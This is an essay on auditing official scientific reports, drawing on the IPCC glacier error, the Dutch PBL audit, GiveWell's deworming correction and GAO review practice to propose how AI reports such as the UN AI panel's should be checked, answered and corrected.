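The main conclusions held up, but auditors found thin or untraceable evidence for several statements in the summary that governments were most likely to read. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose volunteer scientists summarise climate research for governments, published the report in 2007, in four volumes totalling almost 3,000 pages. In January 2010 the press seized on the report's false claim about Himalayan glaciers. By the end of August, one outside body had traced some of the report's claims and another had reviewed the IPCC's procedures. These reviews are probably the closest precedent for auditing an official AI report.

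### Glaciers gone by 2035

The false claim was in the chapter on Asia, in the volume on the impacts of climate change. The passage made three claims about Himalayan glaciers:

1. They are receding faster than glaciers anywhere else in the world.
2. If the Earth keeps warming at the current rate, they will very probably disappear by 2035, perhaps sooner.
3. Their total area will probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035.

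The passage cited one source, a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. Four glacier researchers followed the chain in a letter to *Science*, Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010), in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*:

| Link | What it has |
|---|---|
| IPCC chapter, 2007 | Cites the WWF report |
| WWF report, 2005 | Cites a magazine story |
| *New Scientist* story, 1999 | Describes an unpublished study |
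| The study, by Hasnain, 1999 | No comparison with other glaciers and no date for their disappearance |

The date therefore entered the chain somewhere after the study, and there was never any primary evidence for it.

The third claim seems to have a different origin. A 1996 report estimated that the world's glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. Somebody apparently copied 2350 as 2035 and applied the worldwide areas to the Himalayas alone, so the claim contains both number drift and scope drift. The miscopied date doesn't necessarily explain the second claim, whose 2035 came through WWF.

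A careful reader could have caught the error in the third claim without checking any sources. PBL, the Dutch environment agency, pointed out that the same section began by giving the glaciers' area as three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres, about a seventeenth of the figure further down. The prediction that the glaciers would disappear also contradicted the prediction that they would still cover 100,000 square kilometres.

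Cogley and colleagues calculated that the glaciers could vanish by 2035 only if they lost ice 25 times as fast as they had between 1960 and 1999. People, including the IPCC's chairman, had nevertheless repeated the 2035 claim in good faith for years.

### What the reviewers had noticed

The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, so outsiders could find out how the false passage got through review. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by an organisation of national science academies, examined these records. Six experts had reviewed the section in the first draft without criticising it. Experts made 12 comments on the section in the second draft. Two were about the false passage, and others were about missing references. India's government also objected to a draft of the summary for policymakers.

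| Who commented | Comment | Authors' note |
|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben-Gurion University | How can 100,000 square kilometres be left if the glaciers will disappear? | "Missed to clarify this one" |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Some very large glaciers in the region seem to be growing (with references) | Couldn't get hold of the references, would consider them for the final version |
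| Clair Hanson, IPCC staff | The whole section has only one reference | More references added |
| Government of India, on the summary | A "very drastic conclusion" that needs a reference or should go | Boxes removed and statements reworded |

None of these comments identified 2035 as a mistake, but following up either of the first two would probably have exposed it. India's comment led to a change only in the summary, whose final version has a general sentence about melting in the Himalayas and no date. The chapter kept the original claim.

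The authors were busy, since their chapter drew 1,553 comments over the two drafts. But the IPCC also had review editors to make sure authors dealt with such comments, and the editors missed it too.

The IPCC had the right experts elsewhere in the same report. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that the physical science volume has a sound 45-page chapter on snow and ice. One of its authors, Georg Kaser, was the first to spot the error. Kaser told a newspaper that he had warned Murari Lal, a lead author of the Asia chapter, a few months before publication. According to Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), Lal denied receiving any letter. No public evidence settles which of them is right.

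### The Dutch audit

On 28 January 2010 the Dutch parliament called for an investigation, and the environment minister, Jacqueline Cramer, gave the job to PBL. The agency's staff had contributed to several IPCC reports, and it had supplied the text behind another error in the same report. The IPCC had written that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level, but the correct figure is 26%, and another 29% is at risk of flooding from rivers. Because of PBL's conflict of interest, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the audit.

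PBL had about five months, too little time to check everything, so it focused on 32 statements in a table in the report's top-level summary, four for each of eight regions, and on the eight regional chapters they were based on. Its analysts started with each chapter's summary. They worked up through the report's other summaries to the table, and down to the chapter text, its references and sometimes the sources those references cited.

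The IPCC's authors commented on the draft findings over several rounds. PBL also ran a public website for a month, where experts in the Netherlands could report possible errors. It received 40 submissions, but only five were about the regional chapters, and PBL used two of them.

PBL separated errors from comments. An error was an inaccurate statement or reference that the IPCC needed to correct or reassess. A comment was a criticism of how well a statement was supported, and came in seven kinds:

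| Kind of comment | Example |
|---|---|
| Too much attributed to climate change | Thousands of extra heat deaths a year in Australia by 2050, many of which would come from population growth and ageing |
| Overgeneralisation | Evidence about cattle in Bolivia and Argentina, applied to livestock across Latin America |
| Unexplained expert judgement | Costs of adapting to higher seas ranged from 0 to 156% of GDP in different African countries, but became 5 to 10% for the continent |
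| Inconsistency | More fires in Australia and New Zealand were "likely" in the chapter and "virtually certain" in its summary |
| Untraceable reference | The source for a possible halving of some African harvests |
| Weaker source than necessary | A report by conservation groups on the Amazon, when more relevant journal articles existed |
| No chance for review | The same claim about African harvests, added after the last review |

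PBL developed these categories during the audit, so it could have shaped them to fit what it found. The IPCC's authors and PBL's analysts mostly agreed on what counted as an error, but they sometimes disagreed about the comments.

| What PBL checked | What it found |
|---|---|
| 32 summary statements | 1 minor error, and comments on 7 other statements (3 major, 4 minor) |
| Regional chapters and their summaries | 7 new inaccurate statements (1 major, 6 minor, including the one above) and 4 wrong references |
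| Errors already known | 2 major ones, on glaciers and Dutch land |

The new major error was about anchovy fishing off Africa. The source projected a 50 to 60% fall in extreme wind and turbulence, but the chapter reported this as a 50 to 60% fall in the fishery's productivity. The UN's AI panel made a similar mistake in its summary claim about self-driving laboratories.

The error in the summary table was less serious. The table gave a range of 75 to 250 million for the number of Africans that climate change would expose to greater water stress by 2020, but the correct range was 90 to 220 million. Somebody had added up the ranges for different parts of Africa, which makes the total range too wide unless every part reaches the same extreme at once.

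### Did the report pass?

PBL judged the summary statements well founded overall and found nothing that contradicted the report's main conclusions. The IPCC (2010) announced in a press release that the audit had confirmed those conclusions. The BBC's *Dutch review backs UN climate panel report* reported that PBL had not cleared the IPCC of all faults. Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of the IPCC whom PBL had consulted, thought the audit was much tougher than PBL's press release about it (Pielke (2010), in *Dutch IPCC Report Generally Useful, But Botches US Hurricanes*). The results are consistent with all three accounts, because one statement in 32 had an error but a quarter had either an error or a comment.

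The claim about African harvests shows that an audit's result depends on how it defines an error. The claim was that by 2020 yields from rain-fed farming could fall by up to 50% in "some countries". The evidence concerned cereal harvests in dry years in Morocco, and the chain of citations ended at a reference that PBL couldn't find. No reviewer had seen the claim, yet it reached the report's top-level summary. PBL recorded these problems as major comments rather than errors because it couldn't show that the claim was wrong. A citation-tracing auditor would have recorded a dead end and possible scope drift in what was surely a key claim. "No significant errors" therefore means that PBL found no serious falsehood in the summary, which is a weaker result than finding good evidence for every statement.

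PBL asked the authors to explain their reasoning, and many of the answers increased its confidence. Its later paper, *Opening up scientific assessments for policy* (2013), lists unexplained expert judgement among the most common weaknesses it had found. The IPCC had already asked its authors for a "traceable account" of such judgements, but PBL had the impression that they had never fully provided one.

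The auditors traced the table's statements back to the chapters, and they also checked the chapters for findings that the summary had left out. The table listed African crops that would probably suffer from climate change but not those that would benefit, and it omitted a likely gain for Russian forests. Martin Parry, one of the volume's leaders, explained that most of the important effects were harmful and that people need less help from policy to exploit the good ones. PBL accepted the focus on risks but wanted the IPCC to tell readers about it.

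The audit contains small errors too. Its main text says that neither of the known errors reached the report's summaries, but an annex quotes part of the glacier error from the Technical Summary. The foreword says the press reported the error about Dutch land in January 2010, but another annex dates its discovery to February, after parliament had called for the investigation.

### The review of the IPCC's rules

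In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council to review how the IPCC worked. A committee of 12 took evidence from more than 400 people and reported on 30 August. It judged the process successful overall but wanted changes in four areas that matter to an auditor:

- **Sources.** Authors already had to assess the quality of sources without peer review and flag them in the reference list, but the committee found few that they had flagged. It asked for stricter enforcement and a list of unacceptable kinds of source.
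- **Review editors.** They had the authority to make authors deal with criticism but didn't always use it. The committee wanted them to write a summary of the most serious comments, which the authors would have to answer in detail.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The IPCC had no policy for its leaders or authors. The committee recommended one that also covered review editors.
- **Errors.** The IPCC's official statement on the glaciers came more than a month after the error was widely publicised, and didn't say whether there had been an error. The committee proposed an executive committee that could approve minor corrections between the annual meetings.

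The committee didn't recommend banning sources that weren't peer reviewed. In the IPCC's 2001 report, journal articles made up 84% of the references on physical science, but only 59% of those on impacts and 36% of those on ways to limit climate change. A ban would have excluded useful material such as government data and company reports, as it would in an AI report.

The IPCC had begun some reforms before the committee finished. Its leaders discussed a procedure for handling errors in May 2010 (IPCC, 2010). The IPCC adopted one in May 2011, along with new rules on conflicts of interest, and the IPCC (2013) text includes later amendments. The IPCC (2018) procedures have separate annexes on the duties of authors and review editors, the use of literature, and errors.

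Anyone can report a suspected error by email, giving the chapter, page and line, according to the IPCC's *Error Protocol* page. The procedure covers mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. It doesn't cover findings that came out after the report's cut-off date (IPCC factsheet, 2024). An allegation from Nic Lewis, an outside critic, was referred to the procedure within about two months of its adoption, according to *IPCC's new protocol for addressing possible errors* (Curry, 2011).

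### What the AI reports have

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of procedure | Detailed rules with annexes | Published principles and procedures | None in its founding resolution |
| Reviewers' comments | Published with authors' replies | Apparently unpublished | No outside review of its first report |
| Error procedure | Since 2011 | None apparent | None apparent |
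| Age of the evidence | Written over about five years | Newest evidence about two months old at publication | Newest evidence about a month old at publication |

The International AI Safety Report has had written rules since the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They call for an open and publicly known process, within the limits of government secrecy. According to the report's official page, the writers can also record dissenting views. But without the reviewers' comments, an auditor who found an error like the one about the glaciers couldn't tell whether a reviewer had noticed it.

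The UN's AI panel has fewer safeguards in place than the IPCC. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for it and settled for a vague resolution, according to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A draft of its terms from the United Nations (2025) encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report has no declarations by individual members. (Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.) IPCC members don't publish their declarations either, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI panel to publish its members' interests, its method for reaching conclusions and its responses to expert feedback.

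Copying all of the IPCC's rules would have drawbacks. Governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, and PBL credits this with keeping most errors out of them, but Tucker and colleagues call the same practice the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. The UN's AI panel could get some of the benefit without government approval if someone compared its summary with the body of the report. In two of the four claims traced earlier from that report, the body had the right figure or measure and the summary changed it.

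The IPCC's distinction between mistakes and later findings would be even more useful for reports on AI. The Safety Report's half-hour figure for AI agents' tasks is out of date, but that doesn't make it an error. If the figure had been wrong in February 2026, it would have needed correcting regardless of what newer models could do.

There is also less time to correct AI reports. The IPCC adopted its error procedure about 16 months after the glacier scandal, which is longer than the gap between the first two full editions of the Safety Report. An audit on the scale of PBL's is more practical. If one had begun when the UN panel published its report in July 2026, it could have finished in December. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

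## How should an audit be published, and how should the audited body respond?

Auditors should show their findings to the report's authors before publishing them, and then publish every claim they coded, including those that held up. The body that issued the report should answer each finding in public and keep a record of what it changed. No AI report seems to have gone through this whole process, so the examples come from global health, climate science and US government auditing.

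### The $3.41 deworming figure

In 2011 GiveWell, a group that researches which charities do the most good, checked one estimate in *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 report by the World Bank, the World Health Organization (WHO) and two other bodies. The report put the cost of treating children for intestinal worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), roughly the price of one extra year of healthy life. Only one treatment in the report was cheaper. An article in The Lancet and several charity evaluators, including GiveWell, had cited the estimate.

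GiveWell's staff were suspicious partly because another study had put the cost at $280. They wrote to the chapter's lead author, who referred them to a colleague, and over several months they corresponded with six scholars before they understood the spreadsheet behind the figure. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* explains that nearly all the benefit came from curing one symptom, mental impairment caused by roundworm. Three errors inflated it:

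- The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of the impairment as having it, when only about 5% do. This made it 20 times too common.
- It took the number of cases per million children and applied it to a group of 208,530, which made the impairment about five times more common again.
- It gave the impairment a severity of 0.463, on a scale where death is 1. The correct value was 0.024, but an official table had the values for two roundworm symptoms the wrong way round.

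Multiplied together, these errors overstate the benefit from that symptom about 1,850 times. The whole estimate was wrong by a factor of about 96, because treatment also relieves other symptoms. The remaining two errors concerned whipworm. GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* lists the results at each stage:

| Version of the calculation | Cost per DALY |
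|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 |
| Roundworm severity corrected, nothing else | $23.92 |
| Number of cases and whipworm severity corrected, but not roundworm severity | $256 |
| All four of those errors corrected | $529 |
| Duration of a whipworm symptom corrected too | $326 |
| Long-term effects added, which the original left out on purpose | $138 |

GiveWell's staff also made mistakes. When they first wrote to the spreadsheet's author about the errors, they had found only four of the five and had mishandled the long-term effects, which apparently gave them a figure of $385. They caught both problems when they rechecked their work. Before publishing, they sent a draft to several scholars, including the team behind the estimate, who confirmed the major errors. GiveWell then put the spreadsheets online and asked readers to look for more mistakes. An outsider worked through them and, in a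 post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2013), reported a couple more, including another in the original.

After the correction, GiveWell still called deworming highly promising. It thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic and put its own best estimate at $30 to $80. But it became very reluctant to use any figure from the report that it couldn't check. A commenter, Nick Beckstead, thought this went too far, since GiveWell had examined only one chapter. He was right that a single figure, chosen partly because it looked odd, can't be used to estimate the error rate in the rest of the report. GiveWell's better argument was that any worm specialist who looked at the calculation would have noticed the problem, so probably none had looked at it.

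### Letting the authors reply first

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and gives them a formal right of reply. The protocols in GAO (2019) have five stages:

1. The auditors meet the agency to confirm that their key facts are current, correct and complete.
2. They send a draft report and usually allow between 7 and 30 days for comments.
3. The agency replies with a single position and its reasons. If it disputes a finding, it has to supply any documents that support its explanation.
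4. The auditors revise the draft where they think the agency is right. They normally reprint its letter in an appendix, and where the two sides still disagree, they explain their own position.
5. If the agency misses the deadline, the auditors can publish anyway and state why there are no comments.

An outside team auditing an AI report could copy most of this. Thirty days to reply seems fair for a report with dozens of writers in different countries. The team should send each verdict with the relevant passage from the source, so that the writers can answer without repeating the work. Before sending anything, it should save a copy of the report, in case somebody quietly corrects the online version before the audit comes out.

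GAO's demand for a single position works better for an agency than for a panel of 40 scientists, who may disagree about whether a sentence was wrong. Auditors could accept separate replies from panel members, as long as they label each one as an individual's reply.

The audited body has a right to reply to findings but not to block them. Its writers may press for softer wording on every finding, and an auditor who wants to stay on good terms with them may give way too often. Publishing the draft verdicts beside the final ones would let readers see what changed.

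Some apparent errors turn out to be differences of judgement. McGuire, Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, re-examined GiveWell's deworming model, which assumed that the economic benefits last 40 years without fading. They calculated that a more realistic assumption would cut the cost-effectiveness by 60–70%. GiveWell replied that it would use a higher starting value for the benefits. McGuire accepted this as reasonable and added a dated note to the top of their post, lowering the estimated cut to 10–30%. If the two groups had settled the point before publication, readers would not have seen the larger figure.

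### What to publish

The main output should be a table of every claim in the sample, with its citation chain, its verdict and the passage behind that verdict. A list of failures alone is misleading because readers can't tell whether the auditors checked 15 claims or 500. It also gives the writers no credit for the claims they got right.

An audit should list errors in order of their effect on the audited report's conclusions, starting with those that leave a conclusion without support, then those that weaken one, then the rest. For the UN panel's summary claim about new jobs, the missing country would come before the wrong year.

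One complete entry might look like this. It uses the invented think-tank brief on phishing, and the reply and the second trial are also invented:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | "AI chatbots triple the success rate of phishing emails" (key claim) |
| Chain | Brief, then a survey of AI misuse, then a conference paper on an experiment with 200 students |
| Draft finding | Partial support, with scope drift. The experimenters tested one chatbot at one university. |
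| Authors' reply, day 12 | They accept that the wording is too broad, but point to a second trial, cited elsewhere in the brief, in which three chatbots also got more clicks from bank staff. |
| Auditors' check of the reply | In the second trial, clicks rose from 10% to 14%. This supports "more effective" but not "triple". |
| Effect on conclusions | The case for making companies block phishing requests is weaker but still stands, because it doesn't need the success rate to triple. |
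| Final status | Partial support. Version 1.1 of the brief now has "In two trials, phishing emails written by chatbots got more clicks than those written by people." |

The reply improved both documents here. The auditors learned about a trial they had missed, and the think tank replaced a claim it couldn't defend with one it could.

The published audit should include the coders' declarations about their views and ties, and name whoever paid for the work. Publishers can declare their interests too. Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel for naming its donors, among them the Omidyar Network Fund, without giving amounts or conditions. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed below the article that it had also received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers would have been right to feel misled if they had learned of that funding elsewhere, though it doesn't make the criticism wrong.

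An audit needs a correction procedure, because auditors will also misread sources. GAO's *Reporting Standards for Performance Audits* covers what government auditors should do if they discover after releasing a report that their evidence was insufficient. For a volunteer team, it is enough to publish a contact address, keep a dated list of corrections and recalculate the error rate whenever a verdict changes.

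### Should an audit name the papers it faults?

*Frontier Lag*, the statistical audit of academic papers on language models, doesn't name any paper as a bad example. Gringras and Salahshoor registered that decision before starting, and they criticize reporting norms and incentives instead. They do name six papers as good examples. Their title includes the word "misrepresentation", but they explain in a footnote that they aren't accusing anybody of bad faith.

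There is a good case for not naming individual papers when an audit covers thousands of them. In the audit of 18,574 papers, software did most of the coding, and the two auditors had to assume a testing date for most papers. Mistakes of that kind can be corrected for in an average, but they could make the verdict on any one paper badly wrong. Two people also could not have offered a right of reply for every paper. And if half the field does something, shaming three people for it is unfair and probably won't change the habit.

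On the other hand, a doctor who relies on a paper needs to know about that paper, and its authors can't defend themselves against a statistic that doesn't name it. Gringras and Salahshoor's compromise is a website where anybody can enter a paper's identifier and get its audit report. This makes the verdicts available without singling anyone out, although a journalist could still look up a rival's papers one by one.

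An auditor of a single official report has to name it, because otherwise nobody could check the findings or correct the errors. Governments also use these reports to make decisions, so the bodies that publish them should expect scrutiny by name. But the auditor can name the document and the page without naming whoever drafted the sentence. Many people edit an official report, and outsiders usually can't tell who introduced an error. After the IPCC's glacier mistake, people argued partly about whether one lead author had received a warning letter, which didn't help establish how many other claims were wrong.

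### What the report's writers should do

An audited body should reply to every finding and say each time whether the text changed. *NCA5 Author Responses to NASEM*, which contains a US climate assessment's replies to its reviewers, has good and bad examples. One reply explains that references to other chapters "will be standardized at the end of the report production process". Another reads "Text revision was considered", which doesn't tell the reviewer whether the text changed. Three kinds of reply would cover nearly everything: accepted, with the new wording; accepted, but not worth changing, with a reason; and rejected, with a reason.

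GiveWell used this kind of format to answer an outside review of its 2022 cost-effectiveness model. It quoted the reviewer's charge that it had made "a fairly serious error" by counting indirect malaria deaths for one charity and forgetting them for another. It then rejected the charge, explaining that it had used different kinds of evidence for the two charities. Readers can see exactly what the two sides disagree about, even if GiveWell's explanation doesn't convince them.

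Corrections belong in a public error log, like the one the IPCC's error procedure produces, that gives the date, page, old text, new text and reason for each change. Log entries as vague as ENISA's "References edited" are nearly useless. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen corrected a sentence by printing the original next to the replacement. The document also credits the Happier Lives Institute for the criticism that led GiveWell to adjust its model.

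Old versions should stay online with a date and a warning. *Cost-Effectiveness in $/DALY for Deworming Interventions* (Sinick, 2011) now opens with a notice that it is out of date and that GiveWell has kept it for transparency. An independent archive should hold copies too, because governments can delete their own reports. CBS News reported that the Trump administration had removed past editions of the US climate assessment from government websites.

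The deworming case also shows why a correction has to reach the people who reused the claim. Colin Mathers, one of the researchers behind the official severity table, told GiveWell that his team had noticed the swapped values and fixed them in WHO's spreadsheets, but had possibly left them in some published tables. The error therefore stayed in circulation after his team knew about it. By contrast, Giving What We Can used *Neglected tropical diseases* to tell its readers about the errors in the 2006 report.

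The publisher of an AI report can't reach everyone who has repeated a figure, but it can search for the exact number and write to the figure's main users. If the International AI Safety Report's team corrects a claim, it should write to the UN panel first, because the panel cites the report and has the same chair.

### A second person for every sentence

GAO also checks reports for errors before publishing them. GAO's *The rigorous process for producing fact-based information* (2019) describes the two steps. In "indexing", the team that writes a report links every sentence to the evidence for it. In "referencing", an analyst who didn't work on the report follows each link and decides whether there is enough credible evidence for the sentence. GAO reviews its own quality control every year, and a group of international auditors inspects it every three years, including the quality of the indexing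 and referencing.

Indexing makes the second step practical. Suppose an AI report has 2,000 pairs of claims and references. If a checker needs half an hour to find and judge each passage, checking them all takes 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. If the writers have already attached the passages and the checker needs only five minutes for each, it takes about four weeks. This adds some work for the writers, but they have usually just read the passage, and saving it at that point is much easier than finding it again a year later.

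The same check should cover the executive summary. Anyone who had to link the UN panel's summary claim about self-driving laboratories to page 23 would have seen that the two passages used different measures.

GAO doesn't report how many sentences fail its check, so outsiders can't measure how well the method works. The checker also belongs to the same organisation as the writers and may share their assumptions. The law gives GAO access to a wide range of agency records, whereas people writing an AI report have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. Their checker could confirm that a figure appears in Anthropic's announcement, but not that the figure is right.

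### Traceable accounts

US national climate assessments have a different safeguard, which dates from the third edition in 2014. Each chapter ends with a "traceable account" for every one of its key messages, in which the authors explain how they reached it. In the fifth edition, from 2023, each account has three parts. The table shows what they could have contained for the UN panel's claim about self-driving laboratories:

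| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of evidence base | One 2025 paper. A new method collected at least ten times as much data as older self-driving laboratories did, in tests on one kind of crystal. |
| Major uncertainties and research gaps | Whether ten times the data leads to faster discoveries, and how either method compares with human chemists. |
| Description of confidence and likelihood | Low confidence that the method makes discovery ten times faster. |

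Somebody who had written those three entries could hardly have gone on to claim a tenfold gain in the speed of discovery.

The third part covers likelihood and confidence, which people often confuse. *Documenting Uncertainty*, a guide for readers of one US assessment, defines likelihood as the chance that something happens, and "very likely" means a chance of at least 9 in 10. Confidence describes the evidence and the agreement among experts. It runs from low, for inconclusive evidence or disagreement, to very high, for strong evidence and high consensus. Scientists can therefore have high confidence that an event is unlikely.

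The National Academies' *Review of the Draft Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2023) praised the accounts for helping to document the state of knowledge but asked for a more consistent framework. A much harsher review, the draft *Critique of the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2025), calls the accounts in two chapters uneven and often superficial. Its main example is the assessment's high confidence that hurricanes were bringing heavier rain and higher storm surges, for which the critics found no journal article or specific dataset anywhere in the chapter. If the critics are right, the chapter included an account without the evidence it was meant to provide. Even with such accounts, an outside checker would still have to open the sources.

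### When critics want the report to fail

That critique came from the Climate Working Group, whose five members were handpicked by the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, according to E&E News' *DOE sees bigger role for climate contrarians, records show*. A lawsuit made the critique public. Union of Concerned Scientists' *What a Recent Court Win Reveals About the Trump Administration's Unlawful Attacks* argues that the released documents show an intent to weaken the assessment. The Union was a party to the lawsuit, but the Climate Working Group's own related draft, *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, makes the group's aims clear by concluding that the government must replace the whole assessment.

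The evidence about citations doesn't support such a large conclusion. The critics acknowledge that they didn't audit in detail how the assessment uses its sources, and write that their "spot checks suggest a pattern". Examples that critics pick themselves can show that errors exist but not how common they are. They also blame the assessment's authors for an icon that opened a contact form instead of information about the data behind a figure. The government removed past editions from its websites, which may have contributed to this problem.

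Still, a hostile critic can be right about a citation. The assessment reports that average precipitation in the central and eastern US was 5–15% higher in 2002–2021 than in 1901–1960, and attributes this trend to climate change. The critics object that the study cited for this didn't analyse the years 2002 to 2021, and since it dates from 2018, it couldn't have covered them all. The assessment may cite it only for the cause of the trend, though the critics say it doesn't support that either. Anyone can settle the question by reading the study, regardless of who raised it.

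Auditors can't prevent people from misusing their findings, but hiding small errors to avoid misuse would be worse, because critics would eventually find both the errors and the concealment. Auditors can state in the audit's first paragraph how many claims they checked, how many held up, and which of the report's conclusions still stand, so that the report's defenders can quote it even if a newspaper ignores it.

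Audits can also create bias by covering only one side. If people who doubt AI risk audit every warning and nobody audits reassuring reports, the public will learn only about the errors in the warnings. Auditors can reduce this bias by choosing documents under a fixed rule, such as taking the two most cited reports on each side of a question, and by using the same codebook for all of them.

Auditors should also record whether each error makes the risk look larger or smaller. If careless mistakes are equally likely to go either way, 12 errors would split 8 to 4 or more unevenly about 39% of the time, so an 8 to 4 split would mean little. A split of 11 to 1 or more uneven would happen less than 1% of the time and would suggest that the writers leaned one way. But the test works only if the auditors looked equally hard for both kinds of error. Will Crouch, commenting on GiveWell's deworming post,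 worried that a deliberately critical investigator could miss errors that had made the treatment look worse than it was. GiveWell could answer that it had corrected errors of both kinds, as the drop from $529 to $326 shows.

Timing is also a problem. In The Guardian's *Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025), climate scientist Robert Kopp said that scientists had organised their own review of the Climate Working Group's main report in less than a month. They could work that fast because many of them already knew the literature, and some, including Kopp, said the report had misrepresented their research. According to RealClimate, the website Carbon Brief also asked the cited scientists and colour-coded the results. Asking cited scientists is a quick way to find likely errors, but they have a stake in how others describe their work, so an auditor should still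 read the source.

An AI audit could follow the same pattern, publishing results for the key claims first and for the random sample a few months later. The team should announce both dates at the start, to guard against accusations that it timed the results to influence a vote. If it finds a serious error just before governments meet, it should give the writers a few days to reply instead of a month, and label the finding as provisional.

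### Proposals to the UN panel

The UN's AI panel has time to change its methods before its first comprehensive report in 2027. Davi Ottenheimer, writing on flyingpenguin, wants a rule that no claim about an AI system's capabilities can rest on the vendor's word alone. The rule would have improved the panel's box on Claude Mythos because members would have had to look for the AI Security Institute's tests. Applied strictly, though, it would also exclude capabilities that only the developer has been able to test, including dangerous ones that a company has strong reason to play down. A better rule would be to search for outside evidence first and, if there is none, to attribute the claim to the company in the same sentence, in both the summary and the body.

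Tucker and colleagues similarly complain that the panel warns about developers testing their own products but then relies on the results without explaining how it allows for this. They also want the panel to show where its members disagree and to use language that distinguishes strong evidence from weak. Traceable accounts would be one way to do that, and they ask the panel to publish records of its deliberations as well. Their proposals to governments and the UN's staff include a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding instead of national donations, and a clear separation between the panel and the UN technology office that houses its secretariat.

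Not everyone agrees on how far to keep governments out. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a council of 40 countries that could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and change its wording by a two-thirds vote. They thought this would make governments more committed to the result. Tucker and colleagues see such political filtering as a threat to the panel's independence. Footnotes seem safer than votes on wording, because readers can compare an objection with the text but can't see what a vote has removed.

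Morse and colleagues also proposed that working groups release their reports as public preliminary drafts, which may be the most useful idea for auditors. Ottenheimer complained that governments had only five days with the 2026 report before they met to discuss it, and asked how long they would get next time. If the panel published a draft of the 2027 report two months early, outsiders could trace its key claims while the panel could still fix them. But journalists would quote the draft, errors included, so the panel would need to start its error log the day the draft came out.
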